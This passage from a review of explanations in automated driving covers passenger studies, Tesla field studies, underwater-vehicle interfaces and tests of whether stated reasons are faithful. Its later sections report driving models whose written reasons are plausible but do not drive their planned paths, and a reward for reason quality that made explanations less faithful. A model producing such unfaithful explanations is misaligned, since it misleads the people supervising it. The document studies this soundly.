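Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude from Koo's experiment that a continuous stream of explanations can overload drivers and distract them from their main task. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* reviews an earlier experiment that found a similar problem with visual explanations. Showing the car's own planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. In traffic there may be a dozen of these other paths, most of which will never matter to the person watching.

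Saying less also has a drawback. In the virtual rides, participants rated the selective policy as less useful overall (3.7 against 4.5), and the difference came from the three events that the car did not announce. Some drop was inevitable, since participants could hardly rate a missing message as useful. But their comments suggest that they also missed the confirmation it would have given them. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." The pedestrian was in plain view, so all that passengers learned from the announcement was that the car had detected her.

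For the pedestrian, silence cut the interruption rating from 3.7 to 1.5, yet people did not find it more appropriate than speech. For the mild slowdown, when they were watching a video and little was at stake, silence scored 5.2 for appropriateness and speech scored 3.7. Passengers' pupils also widened more with silence than with speech for the pedestrian and the roadworks. They may have been more alert or working harder to judge the situation themselves, though pupils also respond to brightness.

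People who already trusted automated cars were much happier with the selective policy. Participants' prior trust correlated at 0.79 with how much more appropriate they found the policy, which is very high for ratings of this kind. A single setting would therefore annoy some passengers and worry others. However, prior trust is a poor basis for choosing the setting, because a person who trusts a bad car too much would then get the fewest warnings.

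In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of information a car displays changes what people would do. They showed 206 people computer-generated pictures of two drives, with a short narration and either a minimal or a full display, both designed by participants in an earlier workshop. In the motorway drive, another car cut in dangerously. In the suburban drive, the autonomous car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and a school then appeared from behind some trees. At three points in each drive, people chose what to do, from letting the car continue to taking control.

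The amount of information made no significant difference in either drive (p = 0.33 on the motorway and 0.59 in the suburb), but the type of road made a large one. On the motorway, among people who had been relaxed before the other car cut in, 34% took control with the full display and 20% with the minimal one. The pattern reversed among those who had already been alert, with 33% taking control with the full display and 52% with the minimal one. The groups were small, so this may be chance. Alternatively, detail may alarm relaxed people and reassure alert ones, in which case an overall comparison would hide both effects.

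The suburban drive resembles the stop on a clear road. When the car slowed, only 6.5% of the people who had been relaxed took control. They may have been right not to, as there was a school ahead and the story mentioned no traffic behind. The experiment used still pictures, so nobody had to read a full display while a real gap was closing. Such an experiment can't detect overload, so its null result doesn't show that a full display is harmless.

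### Wrong explanations and misplaced trust

Kaufman and colleagues tested the effects of wrong explanations when a car drives well. They made simulated clips of lawful, competent driving, each 10 to 30 seconds long with a spoken and written explanation, and analysed 24 scenes. Each of the 232 participants watched nine scenes in three versions. In the accurate version, the explanation might be that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as braking for a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third gave the wrong action and the wrong reason, such as merging right for a cyclist.

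| Average rating (0–10) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Participants also said whether they would rather rely on the car or take control. They chose the car about 37% of the time when the explanation was accurate, 24% when only the reason was wrong, and 16% when both the stated action and the reason were wrong. In every measure, the wrong reason alone accounted for more than half of the total drop. When the explanation misstated the car's action, participants rated the driving even lower if the stated action would have caused an accident.

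The fall in confidence in the driving may be reasonable, though it surprised the researchers because the driving was identical in all three versions. If the word "cyclist" came from the perception system, the passenger has learned that the system mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, and has good reason to worry about the next junction. If a separate text generator wrote the sentence, the mistake is not evidence about the driving. Passengers can't tell these cases apart, so whether they are right to lose confidence depends on how the car produces its explanations.

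The errors were also easy to spot. Participants saw the same scene three times with only the explanation changed, and they could catch most mistakes by glancing at the road. They only had to judge the car and its explanation, whereas the people in the food experiment, who often accepted wrong advice, had to make a decision of their own.

A similar pattern appears in the questionnaire by Atakishiyev and colleagues, who had an AI model answer questions about scenes from real driving videos. When they asked a misleading question, such as why the car was turning left when it was turning right, the model gave a reason for the left turn that wasn't happening. Participants rejected those answers in 97 of 100 judgements. They accepted answers to ordinary questions in 78 of 100 judgements. All 20 participants accepted the answer that the car was going straight because of a green light. That answer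 fits the scene, but the model wasn't driving the car and had no access to the driver's reason.

In both experiments, an explanation was "wrong" if it did not match the visible scene, so one that matched the scene but misrepresented the planner would have counted as accurate. The safety driver's belief that the robotaxi had seen the cyclist was an error of this kind, and these results give no evidence that people would notice one. The results do suggest that visible mistakes make people trust a company less, which gives the company a reason to make explanations fit the scene whether or not they are faithful to the planner.

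Testing whether explanations create unwarranted trust in a car requires combining a convincing explanation with a bad decision and measuring trust. None of these experiments did this. Kaufman and colleagues combined bad explanations with good driving. Hamid and colleagues used a virtual car that handled every event properly, and average trust was the same under both policies. Molaei and colleagues showed crashes but tested comprehension. Earlier research cited by Kaufman and colleagues found that explanations do little to build trust when a system performs poorly, but this is reassuring only about failures that people can see.

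Gyevnar and colleagues asked raters whether an explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to, which is a better question than how much they trusted it. Explanations that gave causes or purposes scored only slightly higher than "what if" explanations. Raters who thought they could judge when to trust the car may have been mistaken, and the experiment did not check.

When a car displays its planned path, a rise in trust is hard to interpret. A car with a poor planner could draw its path as neatly as one with a good planner, and users might trust both equally. But if the displayed path came directly from the planner, it could also let users see a bad plan before the car carried it out. A path running straight through the cyclist would have shown the Motional safety driver at once that the theory was wrong. An experiment in which every planned path is sensible can measure whether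 the display raises trust, but not whether it helps users notice a bad plan.

### What a scripted ride leaves out

Participants in these experiments could not get hurt. Tanevska and colleagues gave people the option of checking their phone while the car drove, but neither doing so nor taking control by mistake carried any risk. People who say how much they would rely on a car are predicting their own behaviour, and they may predict it badly. Road studies with a hidden human driver add real movement and traffic, though the car's automation is still faked.

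The exposure was also short. The clips lasted half a minute at most, and the virtual rides took about an hour, including questionnaires. Of the 41 passengers, 33 had never been in an automated vehicle, so their ratings partly reflected novelty. An announcement that reassures someone on her first ride may irritate her by the thirtieth. People also have no time to become complacent in a short experiment.

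As in the games, failures were far more common than on the road. Two-thirds of the explanations in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues were wrong, and every clip in the second experiment by Molaei and colleagues showed a crash or near-crash. This can distort people's mental models. After watching those clips, participants wrongly answered that automated cars cannot recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them. People had driven the cars in the clips, and the researchers had rewritten notes on human mistakes as if a machine had made them. One reply attributed a near-crash to the car's attention being on "communication", and a participant in the first experiment objected to the priority given to "server communication", although no machine had acted for that reason.

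The origin of the explanations limits what all these experiments can say about real cars:

| Study | What people saw | Where the explanations came from |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | Simulated clips | The researchers |
| Molaei and colleagues | Footage of human drivers | Experts' notes, reworded, and a language model given those notes |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Animations from above | Other participants |
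| Tanevska and colleagues | Computer-generated still pictures | The researchers, using displays based on a workshop |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Scenes from driving videos | An AI model that took no part in the driving |
| Hamid and colleagues | A virtual ride | Messages the researchers recorded in advance |

None of the explanations in the table came from a planner. The online study that accompanied CW-Net differs, because CW-Net takes part in the planning. A researcher who scripts a pedestrian into the road knows why the virtual car stopped, and can write a short, relevant explanation and show it on time. A real planner might produce a label that flickers, comes late or names something the passenger can't see. It might also give a true reason that sounds absurd, such as stopping for steam. People in a survey like these would probably judge that explanation to be an error, although it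 is the one a test engineer would most want to read.

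## Field studies of people with real machines

People who drive automated cars daily for months have to act on what the car does. Researchers have filmed such drivers, interviewed them and measured their heart rates, but have rarely tested explanations on them. The studies that did test explanations in moving vehicles put participants in the position of passengers, who did not have to supervise the driving.

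### Six months with a Tesla

In 2017 Mica Endsley published a naturalistic study of the Tesla Model S in which she was the only participant. She drove the car for six months and rated her workload, satisfaction and trust along the way. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues summarise her results in *Acclimatizing to automation*. Her situation awareness, meaning her grasp of what was happening around her, improved with the automation on. She had to attend less to controlling the car, so she could look more at traffic and road signs. Her workload averaged about 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 5 in the first two months and 1.0 in the next two. Her trust rose gradually over the six months.

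The surprises came from the car itself, whose automation switched on or off when she didn't expect it to. The automation helped her follow the traffic, but she was sometimes confused about which mode it was in. Her attention also lapsed.

Explaining why the planner chose its path would not have cleared up this confusion. If the car has stopped steering, the driver needs to know that immediately, and the planner's choice of path no longer matters. The Motional safety driver made a related mistake by crediting the planner with a stop that the emergency brake had made. In both cases, the driver first needed to know which part of the system was in control.

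One driver's experience is weak evidence for general claims. Endsley is a human-factors specialist, so she may have noticed lapses that another owner would miss. Her rising trust is hard to interpret because she may have learned what the car could do or may just have got used to it.

Drivers can get used to Tesla's Autopilot in about an hour. Heikoop and colleagues had nine employees of a car company use it on British motorways, following a lead car for 32 minutes each way. Their heart rates fell over time, as did their self-reported workload, which averaged 19% of the maximum. They took back control nine times on the first drive and four times on the second. On one of the drives they also had to press a button each time they passed under a bridge, and they did so for 88% of the bridges.

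Low workload could mean that drivers have attention to spare for an explanation, or that they aren't supervising much. In an earlier road test, 12 drivers used Autopilot for about 20 minutes each and also rated their workload at 19%. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* analyses video from what appears to be the same test and concludes that the drivers did not get proper support for their monitoring role.

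Drivers' spare attention also depends on the road and on their experience with the car. In another test that Heikoop and colleagues review, newcomers to the Tesla rated their workload at 25% on a fairly empty motorway and 43% on a busy city ring road. Drivers who knew the car rated theirs at 10% and 24%. The groups had only seven or eight people each, but the differences are large enough that a display a practised driver can read on an empty motorway may be too much for a newcomer in city traffic.

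### What owners and safety drivers work out for themselves

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) followed a larger group, 120 drivers, for four weeks each, over a total of 216,585 miles. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise it all the time. Researchers have to ask drivers what they think the automation is doing, because recordings only show how they use it.

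In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Tesla had warned Beta users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The warning listed some places that needed extra care, such as blind corners and junctions, but didn't describe what the software might do wrong there.

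In the interviews, the systems fell short of drivers' expectations of safety in bad weather, on poor roads and wherever the technology reached its limits. Some drivers followed the safety instructions less consistently than others. Suryana and colleagues also cite research in which Tesla drivers began to watch the road like passengers after the system had driven reliably for long periods, and in extreme cases fell asleep. The average owner may be less careful than the people interviewed, because the interviewers found participants through Tesla groups on social media and Tesla had used safety scores to choose its Beta users.

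Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Full Self-Driving. They argue that owners are legally and morally responsible for the car's behaviour but lack the stable information, training and control they need to supervise it well. From the earlier interviews, they conclude that drivers rely too much on the system and intervene late partly because they can't see or understand how it makes decisions.

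This diagnosis is plausible, but interviews can't establish that explanations would solve the problem. An explanation can't help a driver who has fallen asleep, and a driver who has stopped watching the road may not be watching the screen either.

Mukherjee and colleagues also summarise Chu and colleagues' study of 26 safety drivers, who are closer to the robotaxi case than owners are. These drivers had to cope with defective algorithms and unpredictable driving. They steered or braked in anticipation, took over early and relied heavily on informal tips from colleagues.

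Taking over early avoids danger, but a driver who always does so before a certain junction never learns whether the car would have managed it. The engineers don't learn this either, and Mukherjee and colleagues cite Stilgoe's observation that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. If the car showed its planned path early enough, drivers could check their theories about its behavior without waiting for a mistake. A fair test of such a display would compare it with the tips safety drivers already get from coworkers.

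Owners may also stop regarding failures as a problem. According to Heikoop and colleagues, a survey of 121 Tesla owners by Dikmen and Burns found that failures, such as not detecting the lanes, were frequent but that owners did not consider them risky. Most still thought it important to stay alert and know the system's limits. They may have been coping well with the failures, or they may have come to assume that failures are harmless after experiencing many that were.

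Drivers' own videos give a rough idea of what goes wrong. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 clips of minor failures from video sites. In 43% the car changed lanes dangerously or took the wrong fork, in 31% it failed to keep steadily to its lane, in 20% it braked hard after failing to recognise an obstacle, and in 7% it broke a traffic rule. People choose which clips to post, so these are not the rates on the road. But they suggest that explaining only unexpected stops would leave out many of the failures drivers notice.

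Xiang and colleagues state that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognise the danger beforehand, but this figure is based on the judgements of people recruited online to watch the clips, not those of the drivers in the cars. The drivers may have done better, because they could feel the car move and knew the road, or worse, if they were looking at their phones.

### Explanations in moving vehicles

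Researchers who want to test explanations on the road often lack a car that can safely drive itself. In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim and colleagues used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person took the place of the automation on a real road. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, participants preferred receiving explanations in critical and risky traffic to seeing them continuously. This fits the simulator findings that constant explanations can overload people.

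Designers would be mistaken to turn this preference directly into a rule, because a car can limit its explanations to risky moments only if it detects the risk. In the Motional robotaxi, a display that came on only when the car detected danger might have stayed blank until the emergency brake activated. With a continuous display, the driver could at least have noticed that the cyclist was missing from it.

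Using a hidden human driver also limits what such a study can test. A competent driver stops for things that are really there, so passengers don't experience the odd failures of a neural network. As in the scripted rides, there is no planner, so the study can't test whether explanations faithfully describe a planner's decisions.

*Don't Fail Me!* (2023) covers failures, but in a driving simulator rather than on a road. It is the last of four experiments that Tobias Schneider (2025) presents in *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, on telling first-time passengers what the car perceives and intends. This information had a positive effect in the first three experiments. In the fourth, where the failures put nobody in danger, it was of limited help, and Schneider concludes that such situations need a different approach.

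An earlier experiment in the thesis suggests one reason. Forty people watched a recorded shuttle ride, and half of them saw lights and outlines marking whatever the shuttle was reacting to. Of the 20 people who saw this display, 12 remarked that the shuttle was slow to detect situations, compared with two of the 20 who didn't see it. Both groups thought the ride was slow, but the display led people to blame the shuttle's decisions.

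Mukherjee and colleagues describe a similar "transparency paradox", in which very specific explanations can reveal a car's errors and make people more anxious without making them feel safer. Passengers who can't intervene may gain nothing from this anxiety, but a safety driver might gain a lot, as long as the errors are real and the explanation leaves time to react.

In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, Helen Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) report eight field studies from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Their vehicles drove themselves, with a safety operator on board as German law requires. They give a total of 144 participants, though the numbers they list for the separate studies add up to 143. Only 108 of these people rode in an automated vehicle in real traffic, and only 50 of those took part in studies that compared displays. Of the rest, 18 rode bicycles,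 11 watched videos indoors and six took a shuttle around a quiet campus.

In one comparison, 36 people took an eight-minute shuttle ride through a 30 km/h zone, half of them with a visualisation of the shuttle's driving data. Those who saw it found the shuttle easier to use and more enjoyable, and felt more in control, although the display gave them no additional control.

The Karlsruhe results only weakly support the team's conclusion that the visualisation improved people's understanding of the shuttle's actions. The questionnaire covered transparency, trust, perceived safety, ease of use, enjoyment and control, but only the last three showed significant differences. The team did not ask passengers to predict what the shuttle would do next, so the study had no direct test of understanding.

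The other comparison tested two displays with 14 passengers. The simpler display showed only the shuttle's speed and the surroundings as its laser scanner detected them. The fuller one added a map and an indicator for autonomous mode. The researchers expected the fuller display to do better, but passengers rated the ride easier to understand and better overall with the simpler one. The researchers suggest that technical problems or a wish to please may have affected the ratings.

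If the result is real, it may be because passengers need different information than drivers do. Endsley had to know when the car was driving itself, so a clear mode indicator would have helped her. Shuttle passengers have no driving to take over, so the indicator is just clutter to them.

The other Karlsruhe studies did not test explanations. Those in the automated car mostly developed ways to measure how passengers experience a ride. In the largest, 32 passengers wore a breathing belt and rated moments of the ride on a tablet. Their breathing quickened at similar places, mainly junctions, and they tended to enter ratings shortly afterwards. Six passengers had one of their ten fastest breathing rates at a spot where the car changed lanes unusually close to the kerb.

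Such measurements could help designers find where passengers are uneasy, including places passengers forget to mention later. They don't show what a passenger wants to know. Talking also affects breathing, and the team had noted in an earlier study that conversations with the safety operator might have caused some peaks.

### Vehicles out of sight

The operator of an underwater vehicle can't watch it directly, and contact with it is limited and often unreliable. Helen Hastie, David Robb and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University developed MIRIAM, a chat interface that runs beside the operator's map of the mission. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIRIAM generates explanations.

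An expert watches recordings of missions and says aloud why the vehicle acts as it does. The researchers turn these remarks into a decision tree of possible reasons. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM checks the tree against the current state and history of the mission. It then lists the reasons that fit and rates its confidence in each as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). In one example, it lists two possible reasons, getting a GPS fix and moving to a safe depth, both with medium confidence. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM has more data and gives the GPS fix as the reason, with high confidence. It can also answer "why not" questions, for instance by explaining that the vehicle may not take a GPS fix during that part of its journey.

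These explanations are post hoc, since they come from an expert's account of the vehicle's behaviour and not from its software. The researchers see this as an advantage because the method works with any type of control system, including deep neural networks. An expert who knows a vehicle's written procedures may well identify the right reason, but with a neural network the expert would be guessing, much like the players who supplied reasons for the Frogger agent. The confidence levels don't solve this problem, because they depend on how well each reason in the tree fits the mission data, and the real reason may not be in the tree.

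Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested three styles of explanation on 21 professionals who worked with software for underwater vehicles. The participants answered an online questionnaire about three mission videos, so no real vehicle was at risk. One group saw several detailed reasons, another saw a single detailed reason, and the third saw several brief reasons.

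People given several brief reasons gave the highest ratings for how much the explanations improved their understanding, averaging 5.9 out of 7. The average was 5.3 among people given several detailed reasons and 5.0 among those given a single reason. Each group had only seven people, and they judged their own understanding instead of taking a test.

Listing several reasons makes sense when the data are incomplete. In one of the three missions, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first question and the second, so operators given only one reason would have started with the wrong one. Informal feedback from users suggested that words such as "likely" may reduce confidence in the system. This may be appropriate, because an operator should be less confident when the system is unsure. Hamid and colleagues cite car research in which communicating the system's uncertainty helped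 people judge what it could do.

Pilots had some of these difficulties long before drivers did. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (2019) reports that by 1983 some aircraft had systems to keep pilots out of dangerous attitudes, and autopilots could follow large parts of a planned route. People hoped that this would free pilots to look out for trouble. It relieved them of tedious work, but it also changed the task of flying, and pilots began to have new kinds of problems with the automation. Endsley similarly had more attention for the traffic but new confusion about the car.

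The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on some fighter aircraft takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It acts so late that the pilot has no time to read an explanation, so any explanation meant to affect the pilot's trust has to come in training or after the recovery. This follows from how the system works, not from a test of explanations. The same reasoning applies to a car's emergency brake. A safety driver should know beforehand when the brake will override the planner, and should learn afterwards that it did.

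### What real use demands of an explanation

None of these studies gave explanations from a working planner to a person who had to supervise it. The experimental explanations went to passengers or people watching videos, not to people with a real supervisory task.

| Study | Participants and setting | Did it test explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Endsley | One driver supervising a Tesla for six months | No |
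| Heikoop and colleagues | Nine test drivers supervising a Tesla on motorways | No |
| Suryana and colleagues | 103 interviews with Tesla users | No |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 17 interviews with Tesla users | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Passengers on a real road, with a hidden person as the machine | Yes, when people wanted them |
| Tobias Schneider, fourth experiment | Passengers in a simulator | Yes, during harmless failures |
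| Karlsruhe, two shuttle studies | 50 passengers in real traffic | Yes, through ratings of displays |
| Karlsruhe, three car studies | 58 passengers in real traffic | No |
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues | 21 professionals watching mission videos | Yes, through self-rated understanding |

The studies still suggest what an explanation would need to do for someone using a real machine, though some of the requirements below have much better support than others.

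1. People must be able to read it at a glance. The underwater professionals preferred brief reasons even though they were watching videos and had time to read. A driver has less time, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. None of the road studies measured how long drivers looked away to read an explanation, so the evidence for brevity comes from people who weren't driving.

2. It must arrive in time to act. Safety drivers often take over before the car has made a mistake, so an explanation that appears with the mistake is too late for them. Popular Science's *Humans don’t know how to drive self-driving cars* quotes Endsley's warning that people are slow both to detect an automation error and to understand how to correct it. An early view of the planned path would give them more time than a reason for a manoeuvre already under way. How much more they need is unknown.

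3. It must be true when the machine is wrong. Owners reported frequent failures, and those are the moments when a supervisor may have to intervene. The demand for truth at these moments rests on argument, because none of the field studies compared faithful explanations with false ones during a failure. The argument is strong, though. If the display lists a cyclist whom the planner has missed, the driver has a reason to wait when she should be braking.

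4. It must fit the user's task. Endsley's mode confusion and the Karlsruhe passengers' low ratings for the display with a mode indicator point in this direction, although the second result comes from only 14 people. The underwater interface was built around questions that operators ask during a mission, such as why a vehicle has skipped a target. A car passenger would have no use for that amount of procedure.

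5. It must not make anyone drive worse. For real roads this rests on argument alone, as none of the studies measured driving with and without an explanation. The bridge task shows that supervising drivers can manage a simple extra job, but pressing a button requires no reading. Heikoop and colleagues also mention a prototype car with a head-up display and suggestions for overtaking, whose drivers reported a median workload of 42%. They had used it for only nine minutes, so the display may have been demanding or merely unfamiliar.

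6. It must still help when failures are rare. Workload and heart rate fell within an hour on the motorway, Endsley's trust grew over six months, and some owners began to behave like passengers. An explanation therefore has to reach people who have stopped expecting trouble. Whether any explanation can do this is untested here, since the people who tried one did so for a single short session. A rare failure might need a separate alert.

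7. It must remain valid after a software update. Mukherjee and colleagues stopped recruiting partly because updates would change the context of their interviews. A thesis by Dikmen (2017) reports that most of the Tesla drivers surveyed checked several sources after an update, and Popular Science argues that on-screen release notes are not enough. So users do have to relearn the car, but the idea that explanations would help them relearn it is again an argument. An explanation method can also go out of date. If new software changes when an underwater vehicle surfaces, MIRIAM will go on giving the old reasons until an expert watches new missions and the researchers revise the tree.

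## Tests of whether the stated reason is the real one

An operator can't tell from MIRIAM's answers alone when its reasons are out of date, because an old reason may still fit what the vehicle is doing. People judge an explanation against what they can see, and they can't see the planner's calculation. Asking more people, or asking experts, doesn't solve this, because a false reason that fits the scene will convince most of them.

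An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives caused the machine's action, so researchers can test faithfulness by experimenting on the machine. They can change the stated cause and see whether the action changes, or change the model and see whether the explanation changes.

### Taking the pedestrian away

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h. Its planner produces a six-second path that stops after 20 metres, and the display reads "Pedestrian ahead". At a steady 30 km/h the car would cover 50 metres in that time. If the pedestrian is the only reason for the stop, removing her should move the end of the path by about 30 metres. An engineer can check this on the recorded sensor data:

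1. Run the planner several times on the unedited recording. Some planners include a random element, so this shows how much the path varies by itself.
2. Erase the pedestrian from every camera image and every other sensor record, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the planner again with the same settings, and measure how far the new path is from the old one.
4. Restore the pedestrian, erase something that shouldn't matter, such as a litter bin on the pavement, and measure again. This shows how much the planner reacts to the editing itself.
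5. Compare the explanations as well as the paths.

If the path now continues over the crossing, and erasing the bin made no difference, the pedestrian was a real cause of the stop. If the path still stops after 20 metres, something else was enough to stop the car, and the display left it out. If the display still reads "Pedestrian ahead" with nobody there, the explanation doesn't even change with the scene.

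In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared three editing methods for convincingly erasing people and cars from driving scenes. They chose one that also removes shadows, reflections and glare, and they discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

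The test can also mislead when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If there is both a pedestrian and a red light, the car will stop even with the pedestrian removed. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines an object as "active" if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. Read literally, this means neither the pedestrian nor the red light is active, because removing either one alone changes nothing. The engineer has to remove both, then put each back separately.

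The car's own motion can also affect the result, because planners usually receive the car's recent speed and position as input. If the car had already begun to brake, that record still shows it slowing down after the pedestrian has disappeared, and the planner may continue braking. It is better to run the test just before the braking starts.

A test of the planner's reasons also has to compare planned paths, before any other layer changes them. If someone had removed the cyclist from the Motional robotaxi's track, the planner's path would have stayed much the same, because the emergency brake, not the planner, had reacted to the cyclist. But the car would have driven on, so a test that measured only the car's motion would seem to confirm the safety driver's theory.

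A simpler test changes the model instead of the scene. An engineer replaces the planner's parameters with random numbers, so that it produces nonsense, and runs it on the same recording. If the display still shows "Pedestrian ahead", the text describes the street and not the planner. A captioning model that sees only the video would always fail this test.

### Heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps that supposedly mark the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map each time. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so that there was nothing sensible to learn, and compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks.

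Some methods passed, including the simplest, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Others, notably guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any information about the network. In a street scene, such a map would trace the pedestrian neatly, and a person would mistake the outline for evidence that the planner had detected her.

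Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network somehow. A person can still misread it, so Atrey and colleagues tested researchers' interpretations of heat maps of game-playing agents. They used versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, people had taken a bright patch around a gap in the wall as a sign that the agent was aiming for the gap. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap sideways, the bright patch did not reliably move with it.

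In another game, Amidar, the researchers changed the displayed score in several ways. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, but the maps stayed similar, so someone looking only at the maps could not have told these cases apart.

Later work has questioned both the test and the maps. In 2021 Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that some of Adebayo's results came from the choice of pictures. If each picture shows one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight that object, whatever the network has learned. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular methods for scoring the importance of inputs can do no better than guessing at how a model would behave if an input changed. They recommended changing the input and running the model again, which in the pedestrian example means erasing her from the picture instead of relying on a map of her outline.

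In 2017, Jinkyu Kim and John Canny built such a test into a driving network. Their system highlighted regions of the road image, masked each region in turn, and kept only those whose removal changed the predicted steering. The remaining regions do influence the steering, but the highlighting doesn't show how the network used them. For example, the network might have treated a parked van as an obstacle or as a marker for the edge of the road.

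### Explanations in words

A sentence can make that distinction. In 2018, Kim and colleagues published BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with annotators' descriptions of what the driver was doing and why. They used it to train the video-to-text model from the first section, and encouraged the model to attend to the same parts of the image as the separate driving network. But the annotators had never spoken to the drivers, so even the reasons in the training data were guesses.

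LingoQA, released by the British self-driving company Wayve, pairs short driving videos with questions and answers, and researchers use it to score how well models understand a scene. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 66.2% for NVIDIA's own model and 59.6% for GPT-4V, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. These scores measure how well a model's answers about a video match people's answers, so a model can do well without ever having driven the car.

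In the newest systems, called vision-language-action models, the same model writes the reason and produces the path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a prominent example, take in camera images and the car's recent motion, write a short reason, and then generate a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA has driven Alpamayo-R1 on urban roads. One cycle takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason.

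NVIDIA first trains the model to imitate examples. Annotators watch the two seconds before a driving decision and list what might have influenced it. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's action from a fixed set, and write a sentence linking it to the causes they listed. This order keeps them from citing something the driver could not yet have seen. People write about a tenth of the examples, and language models write the rest. These reasons are more disciplined than the older captions, but they are still an observer's account of someone else's driving.

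Training by imitation alone left the model's text and planned path inconsistent. In one example, the text correctly said the car should stop at a stop sign and then move off, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and learns to favour the ones that score best. A large language model grades the stated reason from 0 to 5 against the reference sentence. A set of rules translates the path into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and gives 1 if they match the action in the text and 0 if they don't. A third score covers the path itself, including how close it is to the human driver's path and any collisions.

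| Training | Grade for the reason (0–5) | Words match the path | Distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for good reasons and for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| The same, with a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When NVIDIA rewarded a model only for the quality of its stated reasons, the reasons improved but matched the model's path less closely. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful, and a developer who tracked only the quality score would have counted this as progress.

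The matching reward fixed most of the mismatch, but a match doesn't show that the stated reason caused the action. A commentator who accurately described the finished path would score a perfect 1 without having influenced it. The rules also compare only the action, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" can score the same.

### Does the path depend on the words?

Alpamayo's design allows the car's path to follow the written reason or to bypass it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that generates the path has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images, the car's recent motion, the prompt and the written reason.

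Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found models that almost completely bypassed their written reasoning. They built about 50,000 training examples from real driving logs and trained versions of the same models with different information missing. In a three-second simulated drive, a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100. A version without reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. The score fell to 79.2 for a version that had the images and reasoning but not the car's motion and route.

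They also replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model go on to generate a path. The score barely changed, from 92.4 to 92.2. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent sideways motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the text still correctly supported one direction while the path went in the other.

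The mirrored-motion result is hard to dismiss, but the scores are less conclusive. If a model can score 92.5 without seeing the road, the test mostly rewards continuing as before, which works well for three seconds, and reasoning can't raise the score much. In NVIDIA's tests, which covered longer periods and harder scenes, reasoning seemed to help. In difficult cases it cut the distance between the best of six planned paths and the human driver's path from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In simulated drives, it reduced the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. But training on reasons could improve a model's driving even if the model doesn't use the particular sentence it has just written.

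Manalu and colleagues tested how much the path depends on the model's own text in four existing models, which they ran as released. They edited each model's text, measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because a harmless rewording can also shift the path a little. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. Three of the models ran on the same collection of driving scenes, and ORION ran on a different one.

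| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |
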